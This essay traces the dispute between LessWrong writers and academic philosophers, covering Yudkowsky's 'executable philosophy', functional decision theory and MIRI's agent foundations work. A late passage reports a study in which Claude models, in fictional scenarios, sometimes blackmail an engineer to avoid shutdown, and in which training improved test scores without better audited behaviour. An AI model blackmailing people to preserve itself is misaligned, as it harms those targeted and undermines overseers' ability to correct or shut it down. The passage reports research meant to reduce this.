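But the example doesn't show that philosophy as a whole was healthy. Jonathan Livengood said in his 2020 interview that Glymour had built the Carnegie Mellon department from scratch, and that people describe it as philosophy done as a kind of engineering. Not all philosophers welcomed the results. Glymour (1999) replied in *Synthese* to what he described as a decade of criticism from Nancy Cartwright, who had offered philosophical reasons why the group's first methods could not work. Philosophers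 may have been right to question the assumptions, but some of the group's work clearly reached scientists. Carnegie Mellon lists papers that Glymour co-wrote for genetics journals in 2004, on errors in measuring gene activity. This work refutes the claim that philosophers don't do such work, but we can't judge how common it is from one unusual department.

Glymour thought it should be much more common. In a December 2011 manifesto, he suggested that universities short of money could stop funding philosophy departments whose work scientists and engineers don't use. Muehlhauser shared the manifesto on LessWrong, in *Philosophy that can be "taken seriously by computer scientists"*, and said he would like Glymour to work on AI safety. Livengood, who had written his dissertation under Spirtes and called Glymour one of his heroes, replied that judging departments by grants would backfire. Philosophers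 had recently won multi-million-dollar grants to study free will and the epistemology of religion, which Glymour presumably didn't have in mind. Glymour had also written that philosophy departments should shelter thinkers whom contemporary scientists don't understand, but such thinkers are unlikely to win grants or citations from those scientists.

Other philosophers had similar doubts. Schwitzgebel's *Against Increasing the Power of Grant Agencies in Philosophy* (2011) argued that people outside the mainstream have often advanced the subject, and joked that in ancient Greece the sophists would have got the grants. Even philosophers who use mathematics were unenthusiastic. *Formal philosophy is not parochial* (2011), by a philosopher at the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy, described the mathematical approach as just one way of doing philosophy. The Carnegie Mellon work might have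 failed Glymour's test in 1987, before scientists had much chance to use it.

### Whether LessWrong was already Quinean

Eight days before his essay, Muehlhauser published *Less Wrong Rationality and Mainstream Philosophy*, and claimed there that the forum's standard positions had been standard among Quinean naturalists, a movement within philosophy, for half a century. Quine proposed studying how people actually get from the stimulation of their senses to a theory of the world, and asked, "Why not settle for psychology?" Yudkowsky had once written that he had never heard of a central repository of reductionist philosophy about the mind. Muehlhauser answered that hundreds of philosophers do such work, and named Hilary Kornblith, Stephen Stich and Paul and Patricia Churchland among others.

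Yudkowsky was not impressed by agreement on these basics. He compared it to accepting evolution, as opposed to doing evolutionary biology. He wanted to see a philosopher dissolve a traditional question into a particular mental algorithm, and his test case was free will. He saw little reason for rationalists to read Quine's followers if their work had established only that biases affect philosophers.

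Muehlhauser responded with a list of more than twenty useful contributions from philosophy, and Yudkowsky disputed most of the ones he discussed. Yudkowsky counted Alfred Tarski, who gave a mathematical definition of truth, as a mathematician, and Pearl and Gary Drescher as AI researchers. He credited Nick Bostrom to the transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits. One reader joked that philosophers and mathematicians should settle the matter with a sports draft, taking turns picking people for their teams. The joke has a point, because if philosophy gets no credit for anyone who also belongs to another field, its record will look poor whatever philosophers do. Yudkowsky's practical question was still fair, since someone who will meet Tarski's work in a logic course doesn't need to study philosophy to find it.

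He also objected to the suggestion that he had learned his views from philosophers. He said he had invented them "on the fly" when his theory of safe AI needed them, and then searched online for the nearest philosophical position. He added that philosophers' versions were never quite right for his purposes, and that some ideas were "cheaper to reinvent than to look up and then modify". He concluded that LessWrong was not a branch of mainstream philosophy.

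Suppose it takes r hours to invent an idea and s hours to search for it, with a probability p of finding a usable version. Searching first takes s + (1 − p)r hours on average, because you still have to invent the idea if the search fails. So searching first saves time when s < pr. Yudkowsky thought that p was low in philosophy and that r was small for him. But this calculation leaves out the value of learning about mistakes that other people have already found. One commenter objected to Yudkowsky's statement that someone looking at a green cup sees a picture in their visual cortex. The commenter replied that the cup is on the table, and that putting a picture in the brain only raises the question of who is looking at it. Daniel Dennett had criticised the idea of an inner picture years earlier under the name "Cartesian theatre". Someone who skips the literature saves reading time but may not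 find out about such errors until a reader complains.

Someone who works out an idea alone may still have been influenced by others. Another commenter suggested that philosophical ideas pass into the wider culture, where people absorb them without knowing their source. Quine's ideas could have reached Yudkowsky through Dennett, who had moved to Harvard as a student to work with Quine. Yudkowsky said that before he formed his own AI theories, he had read about Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. He could not recall ever using it, and nobody showed that he was influenced by this or any other route.

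The commenter djc thought Muehlhauser had traced the forum's philosophy to the wrong source, and called it "logical empiricism with a computational twist". The logical empiricists, including Rudolf Carnap, the most important here, wanted to rebuild knowledge from experience and logic. Carnap held that philosophers could propose precise languages and let scientists find out what is true in them. Quine denied that anyone can cleanly separate these two jobs. Muehlhauser partly accepted the comparison, because many AI programs resemble Carnap's project, but replied that logical empiricism was dead as a movement and Quinean naturalism was not. Both labels partly fit, since Yudkowsky sounds like Carnap when he wants to replace vague words with ones precise enough for a program, and like Quine when he appeals to cognitive science.

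Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky largely agreed in the end. Both accepted that philosophy can be useful, that its standard terms sometimes help, and that reinventing an idea is sometimes easier than finding it. Muehlhauser accepted Yudkowsky's account of how he had reached his own views and said he had little interest in arguing over whether LessWrong was a branch of philosophy, though he still thought the shared assumptions were real. He had also added a note to his post saying he didn't recommend reading Quine.

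### A bounty for precedents

Some critics went further and claimed that the rationalists had invented nothing. One conceded on Twitter that the forum's decision theory might be original, but added, "and even that is actually Kant". In 2020 the blogger Suspended Reason, who also interviewed Livengood, offered bounties to anyone who could find clear precedents in mainstream philosophy for ideas that Yudkowsky or the blogger Scott Alexander had presented as their own.

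The search did not settle the matter. In *Situating the Contributions of LessWrong to the Philosophy of Language*, Reason (2021) wrote that a proper survey would take years, and that Yudkowsky had already cited many of his sources. These included the pragmatists Charles Peirce and William James, who judged ideas by the practical difference they make, and Alfred Korzybski, who coined the slogan that the map is not the territory. These writers were fairly marginal in academic philosophy, so both sides' accusations could be true. Yudkowsky's ideas could be unoriginal while most philosophers were still confused about the same things.

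Reason also found a case where Yudkowsky preceded an academic philosopher. Yudkowsky had recommended "tabooing" a disputed word, which means restating the disagreement without it. If two people argue over whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody is around, one may mean vibrations in the air and the other an experience of hearing. Once they have to say which, they may find they agree. David Chalmers published a nearly identical method in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), several years after Yudkowsky's post. Reason argued that anyone who dismisses Yudkowsky because James had the basic idea should dismiss Chalmers too.

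In a discussion under *A reply to Mark Linsenmayer about philosophy*, one commenter credited David Hume with the first counterfactual definition of causation. Another replied that Hume had confused it with a different definition, and that medieval writers already used the phrase *sine qua non* ("without which not"). A bounty can lead people to an earlier sentence, but they still have to judge whether its author had the same idea.

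### Judgments from outside

The commenter djc also defended working in isolation. djc wrote that philosophy sometimes progresses when people work out the consequences of their assumptions instead of arguing about them. They will make mistakes and reinvent things, but they will also have new ideas, and "Premature engagement can minimize all three." A later reader identified djc as Chalmers from the initials (his middle name is John) and from the comments' references to Carnap and to PhilPapers, a philosophy database that Chalmers helped create. The reader admitted that this evidence was far from conclusive. Chalmers made a similar point under his own name in a Reddit Q&A, calling communities with their own distinctive assumptions an important mechanism of philosophical progress.

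This is a defence of having such groups, but it doesn't imply that any one of them is right. It also works only if somebody eventually compares the results. Otherwise the new ideas stay on the forum and nobody corrects the mistakes.

Mark Linsenmayer, who co-hosts the philosophy podcast *The Partially Examined Life*, was less friendly. He accused Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky of throwing out most of the tradition because its authors hadn't known about cognitive biases, and offered Chalmers as a better model, since Chalmers knows the science in his field and still takes metaphysics seriously. Muehlhauser replied in January 2013 that philosophers don't always need psychology, citing Hume and Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic, who had made progress without it. He said he objected to particular methods that science had undermined. He also complained, with some justification, that Linsenmayer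 had called his view nonsense without arguing against it.

Muehlhauser then appealed to Sturgeon's Law, the saying that 90% of everything is crap, and guessed that the figure was 88% for physics and 99% for philosophy. A reader replied that this made his criticism of philosophy much milder, because it meant that other fields shared the fault. Another reader suspected that he had mostly read ethics and the philosophy of religion, and suggested the latest issue of *The British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, which had articles such as "Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments". Muehlhauser agreed that this kind of work was often useful. He added that his institute planned to "steal" philosophers' proposals for how to act when one is unsure which moral theory is true.

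Livengood had seen both communities from the inside. LessWrong had struck him as somewhere between high-level amateur and low-level professional philosophy, and he compared its writers to bright graduate students who had good ideas but lacked the professional vocabulary. He did not find its theses far from the mainstream. Besides Carnegie Mellon and his own history and philosophy of science department at Pittsburgh, he named Irvine, Minnesota, Munich and at times Indiana as places with a similar outlook. But he had trained in an unusual department. He said Pittsburgh's separate philosophy department encouraged students to think deep thoughts in the hope of producing a genius, and he preferred his own department's habit of chipping away at small problems.

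### Pearl and Kahneman, not Plato and Kant

In December 2012 Muehlhauser proposed a curriculum based on his criticism in *Train Philosophers with Pearl and Kahneman, not Plato and Kant*. He complained that introductory courses at the top five American departments spent a lot of time on thinkers who knew no modern logic, probability theory or science. He thought this drove away students who thought precisely and taught the rest to respect failed methods. He wanted students to begin with formal methods, the "Pearl" of the title, and with the science of human reasoning that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had reviewed in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011).

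Muehlhauser suggested, for instance, that students study more machine learning and psychology of concepts and less conceptual analysis, and more physics and less pre-1980 metaphysics. His core readings included textbooks on mathematical logic, AI, the theory of computation and modern physics, which he admitted had many prerequisites. Students would turn to the big questions only afterwards, and perhaps read some twentieth-century analytic philosophy.

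Livengood replied that this pretty much described his own training. His teachers had assigned more Kahneman and Amos Tversky, Kahneman's long-time collaborator, than Plato or Kant. He guessed that 20 to 25% of the teaching at the top 25 departments was similar, but stressed that neither he nor Muehlhauser had data. He also questioned the 1980 cut-off, which would exclude Carnap on probability and some of Kahneman and Tversky's best work, done in the 1970s. Muehlhauser answered that he had asked for less of the older material, not none, and that Livengood's training was exceptional. Livengood then asked which one or two courses he should add, since he could change what he taught. Muehlhauser's first choice was a course on how to change one's mind, which did not exist yet.

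Another commenter, who had studied cognitive science, thought the plan left out the questions ethics exists to answer. Moral psychologists can explain why people judge as they do, but that doesn't make the judgments correct. Someone replied that Muehlhauser had also included decision theory and game theory. These don't fill the gap, because decision theory covers how to pursue what people already value, not what is worth valuing. The commenter also noticed that the list had no political philosophy, and asked how a student would approach the question "What is justice?"

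Some of the psychology also failed to replicate. A reader of the reply to Linsenmayer warned in 2013 that if much of psychology was "fascinating nonsense", the field might damage philosophy instead of improving it. Kahneman's book gave a chapter to priming, in which small cues are supposed to change behaviour without people noticing. In the most famous priming experiment, students who had handled words related to old age walked more slowly down a corridor. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues failed to reproduce this in early 2012, and that autumn Kahneman warned priming researchers of a "train wreck looming". The book also presents ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use, as established, but 23 laboratories found almost no sign of it in 2016. Kahneman acknowledged in 2017 that he had put too much faith in small studies of priming.

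The research that made Kahneman famous has replicated much better. In 2014 a project with 36 groups of participants reproduced anchoring, where an arbitrary number pulls people's estimates towards it, and the finding that people's choices depend on whether the same outcomes are described as gains or losses.

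## Executable philosophy: the criticism turned into a method for AI

Muehlhauser wanted philosophers to think like AI programmers. Yudkowsky's reference page *Executable philosophy*, last edited in June 2016, describes what that would involve. "Executable" has two meanings here. Philosophers should use terms that programmers can turn into working code. They should also execute the work as a business executes a plan, and reach adequate answers within years or decades, because AI developers won't wait centuries.

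This deadline explains why Yudkowsky treats some disputed questions as closed. He takes reductionism as settled and assumes that a computer could in principle do whatever human thought does. He thinks the case for reductionism from physics is stronger than any philosophical argument against it. People who use the method therefore ask which reduction is correct, not whether to reduce something at all. He adds that most reductionist theories will still turn out to be wrong.

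That is a sensible way to run an engineering project, but it excludes someone like Chappell from the discussion without answering his argument that consciousness isn't physical.

### Free will

Philosophers usually ask whether free will is compatible with determinism. Yudkowsky pointed out that this question may have no answer, because "free will" may not mean anything coherent. He instead asks which algorithm feels from the inside like free will. If reductionism is true, this question must have an answer, because some process in people's brains produces the conflict they feel when they think about free will.

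Yudkowsky had proposed one in his 2008 LessWrong posts. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to take a job. The choice feels open because her brain, like the chess program that lists the moves it "could" play, has to treat accepting and refusing as both available until it has finished comparing their results. Then somebody tells her that the state of her brain an hour ago already fixed the outcome. She imagines physics deciding while she watches, and feels that she couldn't have done otherwise. But her comparing was itself a physical process, and it produced the outcome. While she was choosing, "could" meant "I haven't ruled this out yet", but when she thought about physics it meant "compatible with the exact earlier state of the world". Yudkowsky thinks nothing puzzling remains once she notices this.

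For Yudkowsky, a proper explanation of the feeling of free will would let a programmer write an AI that gets confused about free will in the way people do. He doesn't accept "people evolved to feel free because the feeling was useful in social life" as an answer, even if it's true, because it explains why people have the feeling but not how the feeling works.

That would be a demanding test, and nobody seems to have carried it out. In practice, people check for lingering dissatisfaction and stop when the question no longer feels confusing. But their relief is also the output of a mental process they don't understand, and Muehlhauser had told philosophers not to trust such outputs. Someone who thinks deserving punishment requires a stronger kind of freedom will still be dissatisfied, and the method gives no way to tell whether that person is confused or has noticed a gap.

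Free will is also the method's main worked example, but the original *Executable philosophy* page on Arbital has only a placeholder for a free will tutorial, with a note about whether there is another good example, "maybe something actually unresolved".

### Chess, goodness and questions that don't translate

Yudkowsky says that only some concepts compile, using the programmers' term for converting code into a form that a machine can run. He imagines modern philosophers studying chess in the 1830s, when Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play it. They would write papers on whether the goodness of a move is a primitive property and how that goodness relates to controlling the centre of the board. Someone could spend twenty pages defining a good move as one that is better than the alternatives and be no closer to a chess program, because the program would still need a way to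 compute "better".

The following definition does compile. Let V(p) be the value of position p to the player whose turn it is. If that player is checkmated, V(p) = −1, and if the game is drawn, V(p) = 0. Otherwise

V(p) = max over legal moves m of −V(p after m),

and a good move is one that achieves this maximum. This also defines the goodness of one thing through the goodness of others, so it might look just as circular. It isn't, because every game ends and the rules then say who has won. A program that followed the definition exactly would take impossibly long, so programmers use rough substitutes such as counting pieces. Yudkowsky warns against "greedy reductionism", which here would mean mistaking a substitute like control of the centre for the whole of goodness.

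Chess is a favourable example because everyone agrees on what checkmate is. Moral philosophers disagree about what would count as success, and much of their work is arguing about it. Yudkowsky wants to replace "What is goodness made out of?" with "How do we design an AI that computes goodness?", though he admits rephrasing the question doesn't solve it. A reader commented on the page that few philosophers ask what goodness is made of. For those who think goodness is part of nature, the reader argued, the question is just "What is good?", and bringing in AI makes it wordier.

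The same reader asked how anyone would translate into AI terms the question "Are there unverifiable truths?" or the question of when one thing is part of another. Yudkowsky had more or less attempted the first in 2008. He imagined a spaceship travelling so far away that the expansion of the universe would prevent any signal from it ever returning. An AI that stopped believing the crew existed at that point would have no reason to care what happened to them afterwards, so its designer has to decide what it should believe. This does translate the question, but someone could agree about the design and still ask whether there is any truth about the crew.

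Parthood is harder to rephrase as a question about AI design. A designer can let an AI treat a table as one object or as many, whichever makes prediction easier, without asking whether the table exists in addition to its atoms. Yudkowsky claimed only that most philosophical issues "worth pursuing" can be rephrased in this way, so he could say that this one isn't worth pursuing. But he would need some reason besides the fact that it can't be rephrased.

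### What Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky shared

Yudkowsky's complaints about academic philosophy on this page largely match Muehlhauser's from 2011. Both said that naturalists waste time defending naturalism when they should be working out its details, and that philosophers lack the programmer's habit of noticing confused concepts. They differed slightly on incentives. Muehlhauser thought journals favour established debates, while Yudkowsky thought academics benefit from keeping any dispute open because it keeps producing publications. He repeated a joke that an unsolvable problem is like a biscuit bag that never runs out. He didn't mention Wittgenstein or the profession's attachment to the past.

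The page doesn't cite Muehlhauser, and Yudkowsky had already made several of these points in 2008, so if either took the ideas from the other, it was more likely Muehlhauser. They worked together for years at MIRI, which Muehlhauser led until 2015, and probably discussed these ideas, but that doesn't show who contributed what.

Muehlhauser set out his own version of the programme in MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, in November 2013. He took causation as his model because Pearl had turned philosophers' ideas about it into mathematics, which then became working software. He hoped the problems of building a safe AI would be solved in the same way. He is kinder to philosophers here than in his 2011 essay, because he treats their work as the first stage of the process.

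He also warned that people are much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics than at turning mathematics into engineering, and that the mathematics tends to leave something out. His example was Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Muehlhauser said it didn't quite solve the problem of induction, although some very sophisticated thinkers had claimed that it did.

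He was more hopeful about cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Douglas Hofstadter had argued that two perfect reasoners should cooperate, because each knows that the other will reason the same way. Patrick LaVictoire, Yudkowsky and others made this precise with programs that can read each other's code. One program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate.

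Two FairBots cooperate rather than getting stuck waiting for each other. Let P be "both cooperate" and □P be "P is provable". One can prove □P → P from the programs' code, and the logician Martin Löb proved that a system that proves □P → P also proves P. Both programs therefore find the proof and cooperate. This result relied on the logic of provability, which is a modal logic. Yudkowsky had criticised that kind of formalism in 2008, but as an explanation of possibility, not as a tool for proofs.

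Muehlhauser doesn't seem to have publicly withdrawn anything in the 2011 essay, but he was milder in practice than in the essay. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, which he wrote with Helm, uses "intuition pumps" from moral philosophy to argue that it is hard to specify what people want. Intuition pumps are imagined cases designed to bring out a judgment. Using them this way is easier to defend than using intuitions about knowledge, because people's reactions to a case are fairly direct evidence of what they want.

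He later moved to the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, where his *2017 report on consciousness and moral patienthood* (Muehlhauser 2017) examined which beings deserve moral concern. In a discussion of the report, he recommended one of Yudkowsky's posts on reductionism as a guide to his own views. But he also took seriously a standard objection to the idea that a mind is whatever runs the right program. The objection is that almost any complicated object runs that program under a clever enough interpretation. He said he hadn't studied the issue enough to have a preferred answer.

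### A decision theory for machines

Decision theory is probably the best test of the method, because Yudkowsky worked on it for years and philosophers study the same problems. In 2011 the commenter djc, who may have been David Chalmers, reported that leading decision theorists had missed the main idea of Yudkowsky's first long paper on the subject. In 2017 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had taken over from Muehlhauser as head of MIRI, presented a successor to that paper's theory in *Functional Decision Theory*.

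In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor offers you two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would take both. Causal decision theorists choose the act that causes the best results. They take both boxes, because the contents are already fixed and taking both adds $1,000 either way. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take both receive $11,000 on average, and people who take only the other box receive $990,000.

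Evidential decision theorists choose the act that would be the best news, so they take one box in Newcomb's problem. But suppose smoking is harmless, and a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Not smoking would then be good news, so the same rule favors giving it up, even though that wouldn't prevent cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be silly to give up smoking for that reason.

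Under functional decision theory, you treat your choice as the output of a mathematical function and pick the output that would have the best results wherever that function runs. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who used an accurate model of you ran the same function, so you should take one box. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion doesn't run the function, so you may as well smoke. The theory also suits programmers, who have to decide which function to give a machine.

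The theory eventually reached the profession in standard form when *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy*. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz had refereed the 2017 paper, and he published parts of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He thought the paper made a significant point and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it. He complained that the paper was unclear and didn't mention similar theories by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier, two faults that Muehlhauser's rules for writing philosophy had addressed.

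Schwarz also thought the theory was wrong. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay her $1, and she rarely threatens people she expects to refuse. Functional decision theorists refuse, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz replied that this is irrelevant when you are already being blackmailed.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) described a more extreme case. You must take one of two boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she predicted you would take the right box. If she had predicted left, there would be no bomb. Someone choosing a policy in advance would compare a certain loss of $100 with a 10⁻²⁴ chance of burning to death, and prefer "always take left" unless burning to death is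 worse than losing $10²⁶. Functional decision theorists therefore take the left box, even though they can see the bomb.

Much of this disagreement is about which question to answer. Schwarz accepts that an engineer choosing a rule for an agent's whole life should consider how often the agent will be blackmailed, but he denies that this settles what it is rational to do once the threat has arrived. He also suggests that the engineer could build a causal decision theorist proud enough to prefer ruin to paying. Yudkowsky's method replaces the question of what an agent should choose with the question of how to build the agent, and critics can object, as they did to conceptual engineering, that this changes the subject.

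Worse for Yudkowsky, the theory falls short of his own standard. To use it, an agent has to work out what would follow if a function gave an output that it doesn't give. This is like asking what else would be true if 7 + 5 were 13. In ordinary logic everything follows from a mathematical falsehood, including both that the box would contain a million and that it would be empty. Yudkowsky and Soares admitted that they had no satisfactory account of such reasoning, so the central step of the theory can't yet be written as a program.

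It is also unclear when two systems run the same function. The blog post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) repeats MacAskill's example of a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign in front of positive results and omits it from negative ones. Whether it computes the same function as an ordinary calculator depends on what people in that country mean by the sign.

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024), Kocurek thought that the problem of impossible suppositions could be solved, although he is a causal decision theorist. People don't usually know which algorithm they use, so they can suppose that their algorithm, whichever it is, chooses one box. This supposition isn't impossible, because they might have used a different algorithm. The problem remains for an agent that is certain of its own code, as an AI might be, and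 functional decision theory was first meant to guide artificial agents. Kocurek described several ways to handle that case but left open which is best.

Philosophers now discuss the theory, which is an improvement on 2011. For example, *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) mentions it as one of the theories that recommend taking one box. But few seem to accept it. The 2026 blog post says that no academic decision theorists do. Its author originally counted one, but revised this after learning that even Levinstein doesn't accept it. A LessWrong commenter objected that this count leaves out philosophers who work in industry, some of whom hold a version of the theory.

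### Whether the project failed

Decision theory was part of MIRI's agent foundations programme, which looked for the mathematical principles of ideal reasoning. The programme had at least one clear success, an algorithm for "logical induction" that its researchers published in 2016. The algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. For example, it might give a 10% chance that some distant digit of π is 7. Philosophers had long wondered how a rational person can be unsure of something that logic already settles. The algorithm works like a market in which simple programs bet on statements, and it sets prices so that none of them can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. It can be written as a working program, but it is far too slow for practical use.

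Jessica Taylor, who worked on the programme, argued that executable philosophy had nevertheless failed. MIRI recruited mathematicians and computer scientists to solve its open problems, including how to formalise human values, but they were far from finished when MIRI eliminated the team. Taylor left open whether the starting ideas were wrong or MIRI had chosen the wrong way to complete them. MIRI's hiring roughly matched Muehlhauser's advice to prefer mathematics and science, but one institute's experience is weak evidence about that advice.

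One commenter replied that about ten people working for about ten years can't be expected to finish such a project. Another wrote that the attempt to reduce everything to mathematics is at least as old as the Turing machine, so it would be odd to abandon it because of MIRI. A third doubted that anyone had systematically applied the method to philosophical problems, in which case it never had a fair test. Taylor answered that decision theory and uncertainty about mathematics are philosophical problems.

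The replies show that the method might still work. They give less support to Yudkowsky's promise of answers within years or decades, which matters because speed was half of what he meant by "executable".

### Describing goodness in prose

AI companies meanwhile took a different approach to goodness, describing the behaviour they want in ordinary prose and training their models on it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. Both lead authors trained as philosophers. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, sets out five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization, meant to guide models when their instructions don't cover a situation.

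None of these terms would compile in Yudkowsky's sense. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained that several considerations already settle the answers to many of OpenAI's new examples, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in a hard case.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training Claude, using fictional situations in which it could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. An older Claude model misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on thousands of examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations reduced this only to 15%, but when the examples also discussed ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Conversations in which an AI advises people about their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as the largest set of test-like examples, with about one twenty-eighth of the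 text, and the model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment. Training on situations like the test improved the test score without making the model behave better in separate audits. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

Philosophers can point out that explaining reasons in ordinary moral language changed the models' behaviour more than examples alone did, and that nobody had to define goodness first. Yudkowsky can answer that nobody knows what the models compute when they process words like "harm", so nobody should be surprised when the models behave differently in a new situation.
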